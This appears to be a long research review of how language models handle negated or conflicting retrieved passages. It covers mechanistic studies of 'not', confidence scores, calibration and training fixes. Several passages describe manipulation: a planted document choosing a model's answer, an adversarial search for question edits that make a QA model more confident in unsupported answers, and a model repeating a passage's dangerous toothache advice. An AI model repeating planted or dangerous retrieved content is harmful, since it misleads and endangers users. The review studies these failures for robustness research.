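Wu and colleagues argue in ClashEval that a model shouldn't blindly repeat its context. They mention Google's search summaries that told people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved a joke or a mistake. On this view, a passage is evidence, and a model that has better evidence should use it. A model that always defers to the passage is also easy to manipulate, because anyone who can plant a document can choose the answer.

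Whether a model should favor the passage or its memory depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose the passage is right with probability r and the model's own answer with probability a, independently. Then only the passage is right with probability r(1 − a), and only the model with probability (1 − r)a. These are equal when r = a, so without further information the better default is whichever source is right more often. GPT-4o answered 47% of the ClashEval questions correctly without a document. If 95% of documents were accurate, only the document would be right in about 50% of cases and only the model in about 2%, so following the passage is clearly the better default. For a model that is right 98% of the time on some subject, its own answer is the better default there, even with these documents.

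A model can do better than a fixed default if it can identify the exceptions. Wu and colleagues compared how confident each model was with and without the document, adjusted the two scores to a common scale, and kept the more confident answer. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 62% to 75%. It cut errors from following a wrong document by about two-thirds but quadrupled errors from rejecting a right one. ClashEval contains far more wrong documents than a normal search would return, so the balance of errors would be less favorable in ordinary use.

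Chen and colleagues argue that when passages disagree, a system should tell the user about the conflicting answers. FaithEval applies the same rule to contradictory passages. According to *Thomson*, a model must point out the conflict instead of picking a side arbitrarily. Neeman and colleagues extended the idea to stored knowledge by having a model give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory.

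For the Bills, such a response might be "According to this passage, they didn't win in 1995, but I recall that they did." This seems the best option when the model has good reason to think the passage is wrong, because it gives the passage's answer without hiding relevant information. But a model's memories are often wrong too, and a warning about every disagreement would teach users to ignore warnings. So the model still has to judge whether its own answer is worth mentioning.

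Models don't yet handle conflicting passages reliably. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two passages with plausible but contradictory answers and expected it to acknowledge both. It scored about 60 out of 100.

Automatic scoring can also penalize the right behavior. A program that searches for "1995" anywhere in the response would count the Bills response above as a repeat. A language model used as the judge can also grade by either the passage or its own stored knowledge. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage correctly states that most toothaches can be treated at home, but recommends sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated all of this when asked whether home treatment is possible. Its response agreed with the reference answer, "yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

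## How a language model processes "not", and when the effect is too weak

When a model answers 1995 from a passage that negates that date, the word "not" may have had no effect inside the model, or an effect too small to change the answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, traced the effect of "not" inside several language models, and their results mostly point to the second explanation. However, they negated questions, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", and usually gave the models no passage, so the results apply only indirectly to altered passages.

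### Eight models and a "not" in the question

The researchers took questions from six existing datasets and wrote up to four negated versions of each, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", which gave about 105,000 pairs. Two of the datasets ask about facts, two about images, and two about invented worlds described only in the supplied text. Each model answered the original and negated questions separately. The repeat rate again covers only questions whose original version the model answered correctly.

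| Model | Correct on original questions (%) | Repeated the original answer (%) | Changed answers of the right type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

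Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48%, so neither commercial model did better than Gemma 3 27B. Llama and OLMo can't read images, so their figures cover only the four text datasets. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the answers, including its own. In a sample of Gemma's answers, it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 100 of 102 decisions about repetition.

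Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, as measured by the average log-probability of its tokens. This is odd, because a model that firmly associates Spain with Madrid has the best information for ruling Madrid out. Part of this pattern may arise because an unsure model might change its answer after any rewording, but the researchers didn't measure how often answers changed after a rewording that kept the meaning. The strength of the link varied between models.

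Each model also tended to give the same answer to negated questions of a given kind. If a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital, it will usually be right about Spain and wrong about France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53% of the time when its usual answer differed from the original answer, but 34% of the time when they were the same. The same pattern appeared in 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset.

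### Are these fair questions?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and almost anything would be a correct answer. Someone who heard the question might suspect a slip and answer "Madrid". A model trained on human conversation could respond the same way, perhaps most often when the answer to the question without "not" is well known. That would also explain the link between this response and the model's confidence.

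The researchers' checks don't rule this out. They had GPT-5.6 Luna reject questions that were ungrammatical or ambiguous, or that changed more than the negation, but told it to ignore whether a question sounded natural. Their benchmark includes the question "What is never the capital of India?" They don't report how people answer the negated questions, so there is no human repeat rate for comparison.

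Results on one dataset suggest that odd questions aren't the whole explanation. The dataset uses unfinished statements such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", which are closer to ordinary prose. All eight models repeated the original answer more often on these than on average, although the difference was tiny for Qwen3.5 9B.

Yoon and colleagues don't say whether the commercial models reasoned before answering. In analyzing the open models, they assume the answer forms at the last token of the prompt, which only makes sense if a model answers immediately. Step-by-step reasoning helped InstructGPT respond to changes in negation, so the same models might have lower repeat rates with reasoning on.

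### How "not" reaches the answer

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a vector for every token. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the vector of a later one. Between the attention steps, units called MLP neurons transform each token's vector separately. Researchers use activation patching to find out which of these components matter. They run the model on two prompts, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and see how the output changes.

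Yoon and colleagues measured that change with the gap between two answers, here Paris and Madrid:

g = log p(Paris) − log p(Madrid)

shift = (g with "not" − g after patching) / (g with "not" − g without "not")

Suppose the gap is −6 for the original question and +2 for the negated one. If a patch lowers the negated question's gap from +2 to +0.8, the shift is 1.2/8, or 15%. A shift of 100% would mean the patch had completely undone the effect of "not".

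In Gemma 3 12B, the direct path from "not" to the last token of the prompt had almost no effect (1.3%). A more important route runs through the words that name the kind of answer wanted, such as "the capital of". Patching the path from "not" to those words in layers 8 to 11 gave a shift of 15%, and patching the path from those words to the last token in layers 22 to 25 gave 22%. Other words in the prompt mattered just as much in the second step. These figures all come from cases in which the model changed its answer.

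At the last token, "not" moved the model's vector in a similar direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting the average change at layer 24 returned Gemma 3 12B to its original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the subtraction. The same procedure raised the figure only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B and made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B, although an earlier layer worked somewhat better in Llama. The evidence for a common "not" signal is therefore good for Gemma and weak for the other two.

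The researchers describe three changes after this point. Some attention heads draw less on the word "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others draw more on "the capital of" and promote cities in general. Some MLP neurons then promote particular cities, which tend to be the same whatever the original answer was.

To test how much these components matter, the researchers reset them to their values from the original question. Resetting five heads shifted the gap by 21%, resetting 256 neurons shifted it by 25%, and resetting both shifted it by 35%. Resetting randomly chosen components shifted it by about 2% or less. So the selected components matter, but nearly two-thirds of the effect of "not" remains after resetting them.

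The neurons described as promoting an alternative answer, such as Paris, mainly suppress the original one, in this case Madrid. When the researchers doubled these neurons' response to "not", the original answer became almost 4,000 times less likely on average, but the alternative also became about three times less likely.

### What happens in the failures

Without negation, one head in layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B gave 36–38% of its attention to the word that identifies the subject ("Spain"). With negation, this fell to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17% when it repeated the original. Differences between questions don't explain this gap, because it also appeared in 150 questions for which the model changed its answer under some forms of negation and repeated it under others. For these questions, the head's attention to the subject was 8.5% when the answer changed and 16.2% when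 it didn't.

But that head probably doesn't decide the outcome, because restoring just the information it takes from the subject shifted the gap by only 0.8%. Its attention is better understood as a sign of how strongly the negation took effect.

The researchers also tried to correct failures by strengthening the response to "not". They took 606 cases in which Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer, so the repeat rate began at 100%. Removing what five suppressing heads took from the subject lowered it to 95%, doubling the neurons' changes lowered it to 59%, and doing both lowered it to 58%. The same changes to random components left it at about 98%. In the other three models, doing both lowered the rate to between 54% and 67%. In many of the failures, therefore, "not" was having an effect that was too weak to change the answer, although more than half of the answers stayed the same even when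 the effect was strengthened.

A weak effect could explain why models keep their confident answers when "not" is added. Suppose "not" always makes Madrid 50 times less likely relative to Paris. If Madrid began 10 times as likely as Paris, Paris is now 5 times as likely as Madrid. If Madrid began 1,000 times as likely, it is still 20 times as likely as Paris. Yoon and colleagues make a similar argument and propose a training objective that requires larger corrections for more confident answers.

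But one of their tests doesn't support the idea that failures begin with stronger retrieval. They measured how much the path from the subject supported the original answer before any negation. In Gemma 3 4B, this support was weaker in failures than in successes, and in the other three models there was no clear difference. The extra support might come from other parts of the model, but the correlation between confidence and repetition has no confirmed cause yet.

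*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains the failures differently. Six models were given unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the probabilities of a right and a wrong ending, such as "dog" and "frog", were compared. The models preferred the right ending 92–97% of the time without "not", but only 45–58% of the time with it. Adding "not" moved the odds in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough to make the right ending the more probable one.

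In Zhou and colleagues' account, models mainly construct a meaning for the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", and rely less on suppressing "gas" itself. Attention in the later layers then brings back the usual associations, such as "frog" for "amphibian". When the researchers disabled attention at the last token from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%. By those figures, the later attention accounts for 18–38% of the errors, depending on the model. These percentages may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

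The two accounts differ on how much of the effect of "not" comes from suppression, but the difference between their tasks could explain this. "Gas" has natural opposites that a model can promote, while "the capital of Spain" doesn't. Both studies find that "not" has a real effect, but that support for the usual answer often outweighs it.

### When the answer is already in the text

Yoon and colleagues' failure tests used only factual questions, with no passage. A model has to retrieve "Madrid" from stored knowledge, and drawing less on "Spain" weakens that retrieval. With the Bills passage, it can copy "1995" from the text. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports that when a stored answer also appeared in the context, GPT-2 XL, an older model, stopped retrieving it through the subject and copied it from the context instead. If newer models do the same, suppressing retrieval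 would do little to stop them from repeating "1995".

A word's presence in the text also makes it more likely to appear in the answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Niu, Yuan and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. They found it in all five models they tested, even when the context was a single random word such as "Promotion". The probability of such words often rose 10- to 100-fold. This rarely matters for "Promotion", which starts with almost no chance of being the answer, but it can matter more for "1995", which is already a leading candidate. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), Liu and Chu found a similar effect for whole sentences across 26 models, and it was weaker in larger ones.

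Models can also make a word in their context less likely to appear in the output. According to *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), when a model lists several answers to a question, its attention suppresses the answers already given. So a model won't necessarily repeat "1995" just because it is in the passage.

The closest test with the answer word next to a negation comes from Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model used the word anyway in 5% of responses when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. If P₀ is that earlier probability, the fitted curve is

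p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

which rises from about 5% at P₀ = 0 to 45% at P₀ = 1. The link between confidence and repetition therefore also appears when the answer word is in the prompt, at least in this model.

Prior confidence doesn't determine whether the model complies on a given prompt. Among prompts with a high P₀, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model complied, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it failed. The starting probabilities were almost the same, so the strength of the suppression must vary. Part of the difference follows from the definition of failure, since a model that uses the forbidden word will usually have given it a high probability.

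Mentioning the word can even make the model more likely to use it. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of rebound to the way people think of something more after trying not to. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a more moderate effect. A concept the model was told to avoid was usually easier to detect in its internal state than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder to detect than one mentioned without any such instruction.

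An instruction to avoid a word is different from a passage that denies a fact. To handle "did not win", a model has to connect the negation to the event in the question. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, using short statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA". The model had to judge whether a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", was true, false or impossible to determine.

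Their hypothesis has two parts. Let m be 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then

r = m × p(statement) × p(claim)

and the answer is "true" if r is +1, "false" if it is −1 and "unknown" if it is 0. For the negated Bills passage and the claim "The 1995 Bills won the AFC East", r is 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1, so the claim is false according to the passage.

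Qwen3-8B judged 98.9% of the claims correctly when it had three statements to choose from. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant statement affected its preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant one. When Doan and colleagues replaced the part of the model's internal state that represents agreement between a matching statement and the claim, the answer flipped more than 99% of the time. The same part responded to "failed to", which expresses negation without the word "not".

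These sentences are very simple, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 80% on a selection of more natural ones. Qwen3-8B was one of three models, of the seven tested, that passed all the initial tests. The other four often failed to answer "unknown" when no statement matched the claim.

Still, the result is striking because Li and colleagues trained a copy of the same model to abstain when evidence was missing, and it almost always answered when negation had removed the support. The training and the longer documents may explain some of the difference. But a likely explanation is that the model has to compare a claim with the passage to judge it, whereas it can find a year to copy without making that comparison.

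Copying does depend on the surrounding words. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), He, Liu and colleagues asked the base version of Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from a short text. Later layers did the copying. When the researchers stopped the words around the name from attending to it, the model often gave a different form of the name ("George" for "Orwell") and sometimes the wrong name. So "not" could influence whether the model copies "1995", but the researchers didn't test negation. None of these studies traces an answer from a negated sentence in a passage to the model's output.

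A stronger response to "not" might not solve the problem either. The mechanism Yoon and colleagues describe replaces one answer with another of the same type, which is correct for their questions. On the negated Bills passage, it would replace 1995 with some other year, but the model should abstain.

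## Why confidence scores barely register lost support

When a model repeats 1995 after "did not win", a low confidence score could still alert the user. But Fusion-in-Decoder's confidence stayed mostly steady after verb edits, and on Natural Questions, changing the answer in some of its passages had no clear effect on confidence. This is less surprising given that few confidence scores measure support.

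### A softmax compares candidates with one another

Models turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with a function called softmax. If candidate i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

BERT's formulas for the start and end of an answer have this form. In the invented example below, each candidate answer to the Bills question has a single logit, and inserting "did not" lowers the logit of "1995" by 2.

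| Candidate | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8 | 0.991 | 6 | 0.936 |
| the AFC East | 3 | 0.007 | 3 | 0.047 |
| Bills | 2 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.017 |

The edit makes "1995" about seven times less likely relative to each of the other candidates (e² ≈ 7.4), but its probability only falls from 0.99 to 0.94 because the others aren't dates and were already very unlikely. If the passage also mentions 1993, with a logit of 6, the probability of "1995" falls from 0.87 to 0.48. Adding "not" lowers the logit of "1995" by the same amount in both cases, and the probability falls further in the second only because there is another year to choose.

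Softmax probabilities also stay the same when every candidate's logit changes by the same amount. If the edit lowered every logit by 5, each exponential would shrink by the same factor and "1995" would stay at 0.99, even though every candidate would fit the question worse.

A "no answer" option, which competes with the spans for probability, helps only if its logit rises when support is lost. A model has to learn this from unanswerable questions. Suppose the option's logit is instead 4 both before and after the edit. The probability of "1995" then falls from 0.97 to 0.83, and the model still gives that answer.

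Generative models apply softmax to tokens, so probability is split between the year and a reply like "The passage doesn't say", mostly at the first token. Suppose "19" has a probability of 0.5 after the edit, and "95" has a probability of 0.98 because no other year in the passage begins with 19. The product is 0.49. Taking the square root to correct for length gives 0.70, and averaging the two token probabilities gives 0.74. Both corrections raise the score, so they understate the model's uncertainty about whether to name a year at all.

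Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, warn that the length-corrected score doesn't estimate the probability that an answer is right. They asked a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters 2,860 questions about documents without showing it the documents. Its average score exceeded its accuracy by 57.5 percentage points, and even among the most confident tenth of its answers, only 24% were correct. (For one of the two document collections, a faulty prompt template made the answers run on to the length limit, so these exact figures may not be typical.)

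### When every choice is wrong

Multiple-choice tests show the competition between candidates clearly, because the probabilities of a few listed choices must add up to 1. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *Quantifying confidence shifts in a BERT-based question answering system*, altered such tests so that no choice was right. Their model, a version of RoBERTa, had been over 80% accurate on average. It could not abstain, so ideally it would have spread its confidence evenly across the choices.

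Shen and Kejriwal used two datasets. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of four sentences continues a description of an everyday scene, and in Social IQA, it picks which of three answers fits a social situation. In one test, they replaced the right choice with an unrelated one. On HellaSwag, the right choice had an average probability of 0.78, and its replacement had only 0.20. The model correctly rated the replacement as a poor fit, but the combined probability of the three original wrong choices rose from 0.22 to 0.80.

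Most of that probability seems to have gone to a single wrong choice. The researchers tried to detect altered items by flagging those whose highest probability fell below a cutoff. They set the cutoff at the average highest probability across equal numbers of intact and altered items, which was 0.80 for this test on HellaSwag. The highest probability can't have averaged more than 1.0 on intact items, so it must have averaged at least 0.60 on altered ones, where the ideal is 0.25. Across both datasets and all three kinds of alteration, the method was right only 55–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

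The other two alterations kept the answer choices but either removed the accompanying text or replaced it with text from another item. On HellaSwag, the model still picked the originally correct choice 66% of the time with no text and 61% with the wrong text. On Social IQA, it did so 46% and 40% of the time, closer to the 33% expected by chance.

HellaSwag's design may partly explain why confidence barely changes when support is lost. The correct continuation is a real sentence, while a program generated the wrong ones, so a model might learn to recognize the real sentence by its style. Shen and Kejriwal found no explanation in the choices' length or their word overlap with the text, but they didn't rule out subtler patterns. The result still shows that a model can be highly confident without supporting text.

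They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could decline to answer. It declined to answer 54% of the HellaSwag items when given no text, but fewer than 10% on average in the other tests. Text about the wrong subject was apparently a much less obvious sign that something was missing than an empty prompt.

### Perfect calibration on intact passages

Developers often judge confidence by expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N answers into M groups, called bins, by confidence. If bin B_m contains |B_m| answers, then

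ECE = Σₘ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that the two match in every bin.

Consider a hypothetical model that answers 1,000 questions from intact passages. It gives 600 answers with confidence 0.95, of which 570 are right, and 400 with confidence 0.75, of which 300 are right, so its ECE is 0. Someone then negates the supporting sentence in every passage, so that the right response is always to abstain. The model repeats all its answers, and its confidence falls by only 0.02.

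| | Intact passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the upper bin | 600 at 0.95 | 600 at 0.93 |
| Answers in the lower bin | 400 at 0.75 | 400 at 0.73 |
| Correct responses | 870 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.85 |

If the developers set the model to abstain below 0.90, it gives the same 600 answers on intact and altered passages. On the intact passages, 95% of them are right, and on the altered passages none are. At a threshold of 0.70, the model gives all 1,000 unsupported answers. It would abstain differently on the two versions only if the threshold fell between 0.93 and 0.95 or between 0.73 and 0.75.

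Adding a few altered passages to the test set wouldn't make the problem obvious either. If one passage in twenty were altered, the model's ECE would be about 0.04, which looks excellent. The developers would have to calculate ECE separately for the altered passages to see the problem.

A confidence score can have a low ECE without depending on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a score based only on how difficult each question was. It had an ECE of 0.01 and ranked right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time, counting ties as half. A score that was always 0.5 had an ECE of 0, because half the simulated answers were right. A score that ignored the passage could do just as well on a test set where every passage supports an answer.

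### True or supported?

A confidence score could estimate the probability that an answer is true or the probability that the passage supports it. In ordinary test sets, the reference answer comes from the passage, so a true answer is nearly always a supported one. Training a score on such data therefore does not determine which of the two probabilities it tracks.

Chen and colleagues trained their calibrator to predict whether the model's answer would match the annotated answer. Changing the context to say "did not win" leaves the annotated answer to the Bills question as 1995. If the model still answers 1995, the two match, and a score of 0.9 is good by the calibrator's training objective. The score is badly wrong only as an estimate of whether the context supports the answer, which the calibrator was not trained to predict.

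But a passage that denies an answer is evidence against it, so confidence that the answer is true should usually fall too. Suppose a model has 95% confidence from stored knowledge that the Bills won in 1995, and passages like this one are wrong 5% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's odds of 19 to 1 by 0.05/0.95, giving even odds, or 50%. If the model's confidence had started at 99.9%, it would still be about 98% after the denial. So high confidence can be reasonable for a famous fact if it comes from well-founded stored knowledge.

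This defense doesn't fit Fusion-in-Decoder, which rarely fell back on stored knowledge when its passages all gave a different answer.

Support is also hard to measure directly. Lee and colleagues estimated it by comparing the vector for an answer with the vector for the retrieved text, a method they acknowledge is coarse. An answer that restates a passage gets a high score. "The Bills won the AFC East in 1995" might well get one too when compared with the negated Bills passage, since the two texts share nearly all their words.

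### Searching for edits that raise confidence

Some edits remove an answer's support and make the model more confident in it. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) describes a systematic search for such edits. The researchers changed only the question, which can also break its connection to the passage.

In the main example, the passage says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline San Mateo. A large BERT model gave "San Mateo" a probability of 0.98 when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability rose to 0.99. San Mateo is the only new name in the passage, so it may have had no strong competitor as an answer to either question.

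An attack succeeded if the model kept its answer ŷ and gave it a higher probability for the altered input x′ than for the original x:

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

The program replaced words with others of the same part of speech, or names with others of the same type, such as one place name with another. After each round, it kept the five most promising questions and altered them again, stopping as soon as one succeeded. The model had been trained on SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions, so it could return "no answer".

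| | Word replacements | Name replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Success with up to 32 replacements tried, one round | over 60% | 34% |
| Success with a larger search | up to 95% | 55% |
| Valid attacks in a sample of 100 successes | 51% | 84% |

The researchers counted an attack as valid if the new question was well formed and the old answer no longer fit. Many word replacements failed this check because the new question was incoherent, such as "Who built the monks?", or still had the same answer. Multiplying the larger success rates by the shares of valid attacks gives roughly 48% for words and 46% for names, so word replacements had little advantage over name replacements. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because a question with an invalid attack may also have a valid one.

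The attacks show that the model's confidence can be seriously misleading, but these rates don't measure how often an ordinary edit raises confidence. With the larger budget, the program could test up to 7,680 versions of a question (5 × 6 rounds × 256 replacements) and needed only one success. If one random edit in a thousand raised the probability, a search of that size would almost always find one.

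The average probability for successfully attacked questions rose from 72.9% to 78.2%. Questions where the attack failed started higher, at 83.8%, partly because an answer already near 100% has little room to rise. This is consistent with the finding that models repeat confident answers more often after negation. An answer whose probability falls from 99% to 97% is a repeat, but Welbl and colleagues wouldn't count it as a successful attack.

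Training on unanswerable questions made the attacks less successful. With the small search budget, name replacements succeeded on 70% of questions for a model trained on the original SQuAD, about twice the rate for the model trained on SQuAD 2.0. We would expect this if the "no answer" option usefully competes with other answers for softmax probability. Even so, the larger search found a successful attack for more than half of the questions.

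### Confidence that ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured whether each score stayed the same when they reworded the instructions, and whether it changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. For the second test, they sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Sensitivity is the average gap in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, relative to the variation inside the largest group. The table gives results for SciQ and PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity.

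| Method | ECE, SciQ | Sensitivity, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Model judges whether its answer is true | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Separately trained calibrator | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Internal signal read before the answer | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

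The last method had low calibration error on both datasets and the best average ranking across all of Xia and colleagues' measures. But its sensitivity was zero because it estimates confidence before the model writes an answer. It is a real version of the simulated score that depended only on the question's difficulty.

Low sensitivity can be appropriate. If a model gives two different wrong answers, both should get low confidence, and the ideal gap between their scores is zero. The measure also ignores direction, so a score that rises for the worse answer counts as sensitive. More importantly, these tests changed the answer and used no passages, whereas negating a passage changes the evidence for the same answer.

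The rewording test comes closer in that it keeps the answer and changes the prompt. Nearly all the scores were very stable, but because the test uses only harmless edits, a score that never responded to the prompt would also look perfectly stable.

Another problem with stated confidence is that models tend to endorse whatever they have just answered. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports this tendency in an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B.

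When the researchers replaced the model's own wrong answer with a different wrong answer of the same type, its confidence fell. *Wired for Overconfidence* concludes that stated confidence depends on the answer the model has committed to and depends little on whether that answer is correct.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same tendency in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a question and a possible answer, and placed the answer in either the model's turn or the user's. The models expressed more confidence in the same answer when it was in their own turn. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated confidence as a percentage and 27 points when they used verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". A model's confidence in 1995 just after it has given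 that answer is therefore a poor measure of whether the passage supports it.

Stated confidence can also stay level when the answers change. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) pressed models that read both images and text to reconsider their answers. Average stated confidence changed by at most 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, however the answers changed. An average can hide larger rises and falls that cancel out, and two of the models often gave no usable confidence score. But a user who saw only the confidence scores would have had little sign that a model had switched away from a correct answer.

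### Confidence that falls too little

Models do state lower confidence on harder questions, but often not low enough. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

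One of the sets, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%.

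They also measured how quickly overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 1 means confidence doesn't fall as questions get harder, and a slope of 0 means it falls as much as it should. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was almost unrelated to difficulty. The average was 0.73 for the six chat models but only 0.17 for the five reasoning models. This suggests that confidence can track difficulty when the relevant information is in the prompt.

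Lost support is an extreme case of difficulty, since the chance that the passage supports the old answer drops to zero. If confidence falls only part of the way, the model will still be badly overconfident. The reasoning models' better results on LifeEval may not carry over, because LifeEval states the allowed range outright, whereas a model reading the Bills passage has to work out what "did not" implies for the question.

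### The same answer, read in different ways

A before-and-after comparison also depends on what text precedes the answer when researchers measure its score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Because the answers were the same in both cases, their correctness can't explain the difference of 0.58.

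The prompt also affected how well the score ranked the answers. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt. To measure the effect of "did not", researchers therefore need to use the same instructions and read the score at the same point before and after the edit. Otherwise, the change in method could easily hide the effect.

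Different confidence scores can move in different directions. In one conversational test of Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the likelihood of the answer rose without a rise in stated confidence in 172 of 200 cases. Stated confidence fell in 51 cases. The pattern didn't hold consistently in other models, so it would be unwise to substitute one kind of score for the other.

### The evidence for "high confidence" in extractive models

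Chen and colleagues twice cite CheckList for the "high confidence" of extractive models, but Ribeiro and colleagues report only failure rates for CheckList's reading comprehension tests. The 67.5% failure rate on negated passages would be the same whether the model preferred the wrong answer, "Aaron", to the correct one, "Rebecca", by 0.51 to 0.49 or by 0.99 to 0.01.

CheckList uses probabilities elsewhere. In its sentiment tests, a prediction counts as neutral if the probability of positive sentiment is between one-third and two-thirds. For edits that should leave a prediction unchanged, the model fails only if its prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. Neither rule measures confidence in an answer that has lost its support.

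Welbl and colleagues provide better evidence for the claim. They tested an extractive model and found unsupported answers with an average probability of 78.2%. But they edited questions instead of passages, and they selected edits for raising the probability. Shen and Kejriwal didn't select edits that way, but their model chose from a list instead of extracting a span.

Extractive models may therefore stay confident after a passage is negated, particularly when it contains no other answer of the right type. A direct test would record the probability the model assigns to "1995" before and after inserting "did not", with an edit that leaves the answer unchanged as a control. Neither CheckList nor the study of altered questions includes that comparison.

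## Training and checks that make models notice lost support

Developers can train a model on cases where it should abstain or change its answer, or they can add a separate check that compares the answer with the passage. Most of these methods work well on the kind of edit they were designed for, but several make the model refuse questions it could have answered. Few researchers have tested them on negated passages.

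### Unanswerable questions

Training on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 roughly halved the success of Welbl and colleagues' attack when the search was small. The training's apparent success on negated questions is an accident of how people wrote the dataset.

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT-base separately on five datasets and then negated every test question. For example, they changed "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and in some questions they put "never" before the main verb. They scored the output against the original answer, so a low F1 score means the model rarely gave that answer to the negated question.

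| Training data | F1, original questions | F1, negated questions | Training questions with "n't" that are unanswerable | Same for "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 2.0 | 85% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 42.0 | 31% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.9 | 37% | 34% |
| QuAC (questions from conversations) | 20.3 | 16.1 | 17% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 52.3 | 14% | 6% |

(Sen and Saffari use baselines that include unanswerable questions, and conclude that the other four models repeated the original answer 48–94% of the time. But about half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable, so a model that abstained on every negated question would score about 50 on the full set, not 2. The negated scores therefore probably cover only answerable questions. The table uses the baselines for those questions, which raise the range to 79–98%.)

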